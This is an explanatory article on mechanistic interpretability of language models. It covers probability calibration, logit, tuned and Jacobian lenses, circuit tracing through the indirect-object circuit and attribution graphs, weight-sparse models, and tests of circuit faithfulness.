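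That sixteenfold difference comes from comparing a normal width with one far narrower than any practical model's. Between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, benchmark scores differed by about half a point. Much of the lost correction may also concern tokens that were already very unlikely. Stronger evidence comes from a test on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Transformers can represent this rule perfectly, but with 576 dimensions and 131,072 symbols, the model failed to learn it at any learning rate the researchers tried.

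### What the probabilities mean

A probability of 0.88 for "sugar" is a prediction about how the text continues, not a judgment that sugar goes well with coffee. If 30% of the passages in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continued with "Sydney", the loss on those passages would be lowest when the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, even though the capital is Canberra. A low probability also doesn't necessarily indicate doubt about a fact. Asked for the capital of France, a model may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", which share the probability even though all three lead to the same answer.

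Still, the probabilities can indicate what is true when most of the relevant text is accurate. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the confidence from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For open questions, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

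They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, which are often wrong, but about as often as their confidence implies. This is because a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on those questions, and training should find such an easy improvement. But the model can only do this if it can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

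Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often makes the model's probabilities poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were typically overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained with the same loss to imitate example answers. A version further trained on people's preferences between answers, which uses a different loss, was not.

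Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, creates a similar problem. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that gives A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always gives A gets 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that the evidence doesn't support. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks add to this pressure, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

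Post-training can also make confidence less stable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 changed its answers more than the base version when a question was reworded. An alternative to using the probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that such statements are better calibrated than the probabilities for post-trained models.

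According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a widely used fix is to choose a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on a set of test questions. But the best temperature may depend on the questions. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. Lowering the temperature would improve calibration on the grade-school questions but worsen it on the harder set.

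## What can be read from the layers before the last?

The residual stream has the same width in every layer, so researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to a vector long before the model has finished with it. The writer nostalgebraist introduced this idea in 2020 as the logit lens. For a vector h from a middle layer, it computes

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction forms.

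In an example from *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B receives the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around the middle of the network, the top tokens, such as "been", "not" and "a", only fit the grammar. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

The logit lens often produces gibberish in earlier layers because layers both add information and change which directions stand for which words, and the unembedding matrix fits only the final arrangement. In the made-up model from the previous section, the final vector (7, 1) gave "sugar" a probability of 0.88. Suppose the vector at a middle layer was (−1, 7), and the remaining layers turn every vector clockwise by 90°.

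| Token | Logit at the middle layer | Probability | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | −2 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.88 |
| milk | 4 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.12 |
| mercury | 3 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.01 |

The middle vector already contains everything the model needs to predict "sugar", but the logit lens ranks "sugar" last.

### The tuned lens

One remedy is to train a translator for each layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) replace h with Ah + b before the normalisation. They leave the model unchanged and train the matrix A and the vector b so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one. In our example, training could make A perform the 90° turn. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

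A translator trained to predict the model's final output may, however, add information that the layer doesn't use. If questions about animals' legs usually end in a number, the lens can learn to output numbers even at layers where the model hasn't yet identified the animal. Belrose and colleagues ran causal experiments and concluded that their lens relies on features similar to the model's own. But in a later comparison on Claude, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in roughly the first third of the network came from b, which is the same for every input.

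### The Jacobian lens

That comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to a middle vector changes the final vector. These derivatives form a Jacobian matrix, whose entry in row i and column k is the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry k of the middle one. For each layer ℓ, they compute

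J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the same calculation with the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ. In our made-up model, the derivative is the 90° turn, so J_ℓ h = (7, 1) and the J-lens gives "sugar" its final probability of 0.88.

In a real model, the derivative differs from prompt to prompt. After "The opposite of small is", strengthening the representation of "small" might make "big" more likely, but in most other texts it would make "small" more likely. Averaging over unrelated texts keeps the general effect. Including later positions matters because a model may represent something several words before it appears in its output.

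Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction that represents one token at layer ℓ. In our example, the J-lens vector for "sugar" is (1, 3). In the final layer, the same direction represents "milk", which is why the logit lens returned "milk" instead of "sugar".

The J-lens is more similar to a trained translator than it seems. When activations are normally distributed, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear fit, by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and describes how real activations and non-linear layers make the two differ.

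### Three lenses on one prompt

In practice the difference is large. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The model has to identify Mars as the subject of one of the prompts before it can answer "red".

| Lens | Layers 38 to 58 | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
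| Tuned lens | "red" | "red" |
| Jacobian lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens's readout suggests that the answer was present in the model almost from the first layer. In some layers, "Mars" appears further down the lens's list, below tokens it predicts as the model's output.

Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that is neither in the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the hidden word most reliably in all six, though on multi-step questions it was only slightly better than the logit lens. The tuned lens did worst. At matching the model's next-token prediction, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst through most of the network.

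This may partly explain the results in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post reporting that the J-lens ranked the right answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. But the J-lens also did worse on a task where, according to the post, it should do better if the theory behind it is right. The small number of text sequences, 30 at first and 150 in a repeat, is probably not the reason, since Gurnee and colleagues needed as few as ten to beat the other lenses on Claude. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how much of what they found exists in small models.

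On the larger Gemma model, the J-lens worked as intended. With the prompt about webs, *J-Space* found "spiders" in the J-lens's list at layer 21 and at the top of that list in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything related.

### Words the model isn't about to say

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout from a range of layers was "orange", which was neither in the sentence nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, the top word switched to "edly", the next token. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven".

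They divide the network into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, the readouts contain words that often stay near the top of the list over several positions in the text. After that, they increasingly match the next token. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, therefore takes its readings two-thirds of the way through the network.

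Most of the evidence for these bands comes from the J-lens itself, so the first boundary could simply be the point where the lens starts to work. One experiment provides independent evidence. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

(1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

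As α increased from 0 to 1, the vectors in early layers moved gradually from B to A. From about layer 38 on, the vector stayed near one country until α reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. This measurement did not use the J-lens.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic had invited to review the work, had called for a test of this kind in a draft published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also questioned an estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, since people can usually hold only three or four things in mind. But several vectors can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readouts at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in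 the readouts within the first few items, including words it had not yet read.

### Swapping one word for another

Like a probe, a lens can't prove that the model uses what it finds, as Barez and colleagues point out. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchanged the strengths of two words inside the model and let it continue. In our made-up layer, the J-lens vectors are (1, 3) for "sugar" and (−3, 1) for "milk", and the vector is a combination of the two:

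(−1, 7) = 2 × (1, 3) + 1 × (−3, 1)

Swapping the 2 and the 1 gives (−5, 5), which the remaining layers turn into (5, 5). The logit of "milk" is now 4 and the logit of "sugar" is 2. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, the swap changes only the components along the two directions.

Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed its answer to "6". On 50 questions with one hidden step, similar swaps produced the answer that fits the new word in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

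Swapping the hidden words worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the hidden word to find the answer in a second step, and that the swap doesn't work just because the vector for "spider" already contains some "8". Arithmetic gives clearer evidence. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model computes 21 and then 42 before reaching 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same number had different effects because the model went on to apply whichever operations remained.

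The swaps are less reliable when the same swap is used for many different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 cases and swaps of numbers in none at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers in a form that the vectors for number words don't capture.

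Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space component of an activation as the part that a small number of J-lens vectors can reproduce. To test whether this component is special, they represented each hidden word by a probe, which is the model's average activation on prompts that imply the word minus the average for all the hidden words. They then split each probe into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented later layers from restoring the word to the J-space.

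### Fluent text without the J-space

Some uses of a fact don't depend on these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. The model then said the language was French when asked, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers about the language but had almost no effect on continuations.

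A test with line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with line breaks, it broke the lines at about the right width, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Replacing the model's representation of the forties with that of the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S". The model can therefore use a count without representing it as a word, and form the word when a question requires it.

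They also removed the J-space more broadly, deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, but sparing those for tokens the model was likely to output next. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The same method changed most predictions on ordinary documents much less.

In tests on 14 tasks, the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. In translation, summarising and writing sonnets, it fell well below Haiku 4.5's normal level. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to keep intermediate results in its activations.

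The evidence on factual recall is mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The multiple-choice results fit that claim, but performance on the open questions of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, dropped sharply. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as "automatic", but acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will survive.

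Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to conscious access in people, who can report and reason about only a small part of what their brains process. Dehaene and Naccache agree that there are close parallels, though a Transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain such information in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

### What the J-lens misses

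The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't display the full name of a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis", for example, shows up only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at those points, then adjusted each average for what all the passages had in common. When they used this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "German" instead of "Russian". But the template lens resembles a trained translator, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

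Even a good readout is only a list. It may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these are noise or represent concepts that have no suitable name.

Neel Nanda, an invited reviewer who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts the paper's central claims in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful but limited, mainly suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that other methods can then check. Nanda's team replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In preliminary work, they also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary may have no single token for this thought, so the J-lens could miss it in other models.

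Later versions of the lens try to reduce the noise in early layers. The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues introduced in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changes only how the program calculates the derivatives, not the model's activations. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of published lenses, the R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation and part of each neuron's gate as constants, and reduces the derivative where a gated neuron multiplies its two factors. It gives clearer readouts in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely, so some of the apparent emptiness of those layers was a fault of the J-lens.

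Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens as an early result. It adopts the same change and also deals with positions in the text whose derivatives are so noisy that they spoil the average. The method sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using trained weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. A final filter removes meaningless tokens that keep turning up. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found hidden steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

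A better list of intermediate words still doesn't show how the model computes them. In the arithmetic example, replacing 21 with another number changed the answer, but replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The model seems to add 4 and 17 outside the J-space, and only their sum appears in the readout.

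## How is one prediction traced from prompt to output?

Researchers usually trace a prediction backward from the output. They identify the components that directly raised the right token's score, then look for the components that passed information to those, and continue until they reach the prompt.

### The giver and the receiver

The best-known example is a Redwood Research study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), of how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

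The logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", measures how strongly the model favors the right name. Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name was more likely than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, although its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. This is presumably lower than 99.3% because a third token, such as "the", is sometimes the most likely.

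Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on the patched activation, so it can't show whether a head affects the answer directly or only through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching. For each sentence, they made a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They ran the original sentence, held all other heads at their original outputs, and replaced one head's output with its output from the second sentence. If the logit difference fell, that head directly supported the right name.

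Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) stood out. The researchers then replaced each earlier head's output only where it entered the queries of those three, which led them to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Repeating this for the values of those four led to still earlier heads. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Position where it acts | Where it mostly attends | What it does |
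|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "John" | First "John" | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
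| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) are essential because "John" occurs twice. Suppose a name mover head gives all three name occurrences the same attention score, and full attention to a name adds 4 to its logit. Each occurrence gets a third of the attention, so the head raises the logit for "John" by 1.3 more than the logit for "Mary". If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of both occurrences of "John" by 3, "Mary" gets 91% of the attention and its logit rises by 3.3 more than the logit for "John".

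Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. When they simulated full attention to a name, the name movers' output put that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. Changing the apparent position of the first "John" in the signals from the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping the position did less than 8% as much. The early heads therefore mainly pass on the name's position in the sentence, which is unusual for induction heads because they normally help to copy the next token.

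### How much the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so a circuit can score well on this test without including everything the model uses.

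The researchers were surprised to find that disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. They suspect this results from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference. The researchers could not interpret most of these sets.

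The researchers used this explanation to predict a new error. If the model finds the receiver by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned the receiver again, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

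The study covers only attention heads. Removing any single feed-forward layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. Wang and colleagues did not find out what those layers contribute.

### Building an attribution graph

In 2025, Anthropic published a nearly opposite method, which breaks down the feed-forward layers and takes the attention weights as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

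The method starts by replacing the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, like those of an ordinary transcoder, but can write to the output of that layer and all later ones. The estimated feed-forward output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_{m→ℓ} a_m

where a_m lists the strengths of the features that read layer m, and W_{m→ℓ} contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. This design shortens the graph. When several layers in a row strengthen the same idea, one feature can represent all of them. The version for Claude has 30 million features.

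The model with this substitute in place, called the replacement model, isn't accurate enough to stand in for the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the estimate. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

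With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to a feature t is a plain sum over everything before it:

input to t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

Each term is an arrow in the graph. Its value is the strength of an earlier feature s times a weight that covers all direct routes from s to a later feature t, including those through attention heads. Arrows also start from the prompt tokens and the error terms, and the final arrows end at the logits. No arrows lead into an error term, because nobody knows what produced it.

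Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the arrows' weights and scales the weights entering each node to add up to one. To measure one node's influence on another, it multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds the results. Suppose 40% of the input to a "Texas" feature comes from "Dallas", and 50% of the input to "Austin" comes from "Texas". This path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.2 on "Austin", and a direct arrow of 0.1 would raise it to 0.3. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explanation. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, which researchers label and group by hand.

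### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

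Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

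They then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They collected the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't American states, though some needed stronger activation. This is good evidence that the model looks up the capital of whatever place the intermediate features represent, and it agrees with the neuron experiments on Llama described earlier.

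### A rhyme prepared in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line, because a language model writes one token at a time.

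These features affected the whole line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, and suppressing them led the model to write a line ending in "habit" instead. Activating a feature for "green" from another poem produced lines that ended in "green". In 70% of cases across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers had inserted. For the carrot poem, they also intervened at other tokens, but only the intervention at the line break affected the last word.

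The experiment shows that a model trained to predict the next token can prepare a word several tokens ahead, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes doesn't plan ahead or because the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Claude computes an approximate sum and the last digit in parallel. One group of features represents a sum near 92. Another group combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates features for sums ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

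The features that combine two digits work like entries in a memorised table, and a little algebra explains why the model needs them. A feature becomes active when its input exceeds a threshold. If it reads both numbers directly, its input for x + y is f(x) + g(y). For any such feature,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model first has to detect particular combinations.

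Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps the model predict the year 1995, because the volume numbers count up from 1959. Replacing that entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

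### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the explanations cover only a small part of what the model computed.

The graph's most serious omission is why attention heads attend where they do. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why a head attended there. For the Mary and John sentence, it would also leave out why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is most of what the 2022 circuit explains. Kamath and colleagues have since extended the graphs to explain attention, using the feature pairs described in the section on attention.

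Error terms can also hide the computation a researcher is trying to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also show only active features, even though an inactive feature can determine the output. For example, Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for well-known people switch them off. To explain why Claude makes up an answer about someone it has little information about, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

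Many features are narrower than the ideas researchers want to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Researchers can group related features by hand to represent a broader idea within one prompt, but this makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the method. The tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) generate graphs for popular open models, and researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked with Anthropic on replications and extensions.

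### Models that are easier to trace

Another approach is to train models whose computations are simpler to follow. In an ordinary Transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

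*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. In weight-sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models such as Pythia 70M.

At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well, though larger models improve the trade-off. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also cites a replication by Drori in which the circuits were small and readable but could be unfaithful to what the model computed. To make the approach useful for existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. The sparse model could then serve as a readable substitute, much like Anthropic's replacement model.

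Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, use a model with one layer, one attention head and vectors with two entries, so every embedding, query, key and value can be drawn as a point on a plane. The model has only about 250 trained numbers and takes 10 to 15 minutes to train on a laptop. It reads digits, the number 10 and plus signs, and after each plus sign it has to output the most recent even number.

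After "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +", the right answer is 6. The steps are:

1. The embedding of the final "+" lies far from those of the numbers, and even numbers lie apart from odd ones. Adding a position vector shifts each point slightly according to its place in the sequence.
2. The query of "+" has its largest dot products with the keys of even numbers, and later positions score higher than earlier ones. The 6 therefore gets more attention than either 4.
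3. The head's output is almost a copy of the value vector for 6. Adding it to the embedding of "+" moves the point into the region of the plane where the output layers predict 6.

At the first "+" in the sequence, the model follows the same steps and predicts 4. After training, it makes almost no errors on this rule. Mahajne and Moldwin acknowledge that two dimensions would not be enough for more complex rules, let alone for language, and that they analyzed only one training run. They map the feed-forward layer's results but don't explain what each neuron does.

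### Connections that only add noise

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Researchers would prefer a diagram that holds for every prompt, and the dot products between transcoder features could in principle provide one. But the features' directions overlap in the residual stream, which creates useless connections, called interference weights, between many unrelated features.

Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer Transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on English text and code. One of its largest connections raises the logit of "utions" after "IN", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make the model's predictions worse, and nothing in training would favor it if each connection could be set separately.

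To find such connections, they measure how much each one changes the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the connection adds to each logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. A connection that adds 5 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.001. One that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 84 times as much. A connection with a large weight can therefore have low effectiveness. The second measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the connection, so harmful connections have negative scores.

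Written out in full, the model has about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective ones first:

| Connections kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, so much of the interference is easy to remove. But far too many connections remain for anyone to read. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly as many connections as the original model has weights, the predictions became much worse. In a sample of connections, nearly half were helpful on average, so a better measure of importance probably wouldn't shrink the diagram much. Turner and colleagues suspect the diagram needs different units. For example, if the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech,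 a few connections between those groups might replace thousands between individual tokens.

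## How can such an explanation be shown to be right or wrong?

One of Wang and colleagues' circuits for the Mary and John sentence nearly matched GPT-2's preference for the right name, although it left out heads that the model uses. A good score on one test doesn't show that a circuit is complete, so researchers combine several tests.

### Four tests

Suppose a model has five attention heads, and we want to explain why it prefers "sugar" to "pepper" after "I like my coffee with cream and". We measure this preference by the lead, which is the logit of "sugar" minus the logit of "pepper".

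- Head A adds 3 to the lead.
- Head B adds 3 if A is switched off, and otherwise nothing.
- Head C adds 1.
- Head D subtracts 1.
- Head E adds nothing, whatever the others do.

The full model's lead is 3 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the lead is 0 when all five heads are off.

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is switched off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, which presents a benchmark for interpretability methods, define

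faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is here the lead, and "nothing" is the model with every component off. Head A alone scores 3/3 = 1, which is perfect. Heads A and C together score 4/3, so a circuit can also overshoot.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. To test this, researchers switch off the same part in both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still agree. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts.

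| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit's lead without A | Full model's lead without A | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |

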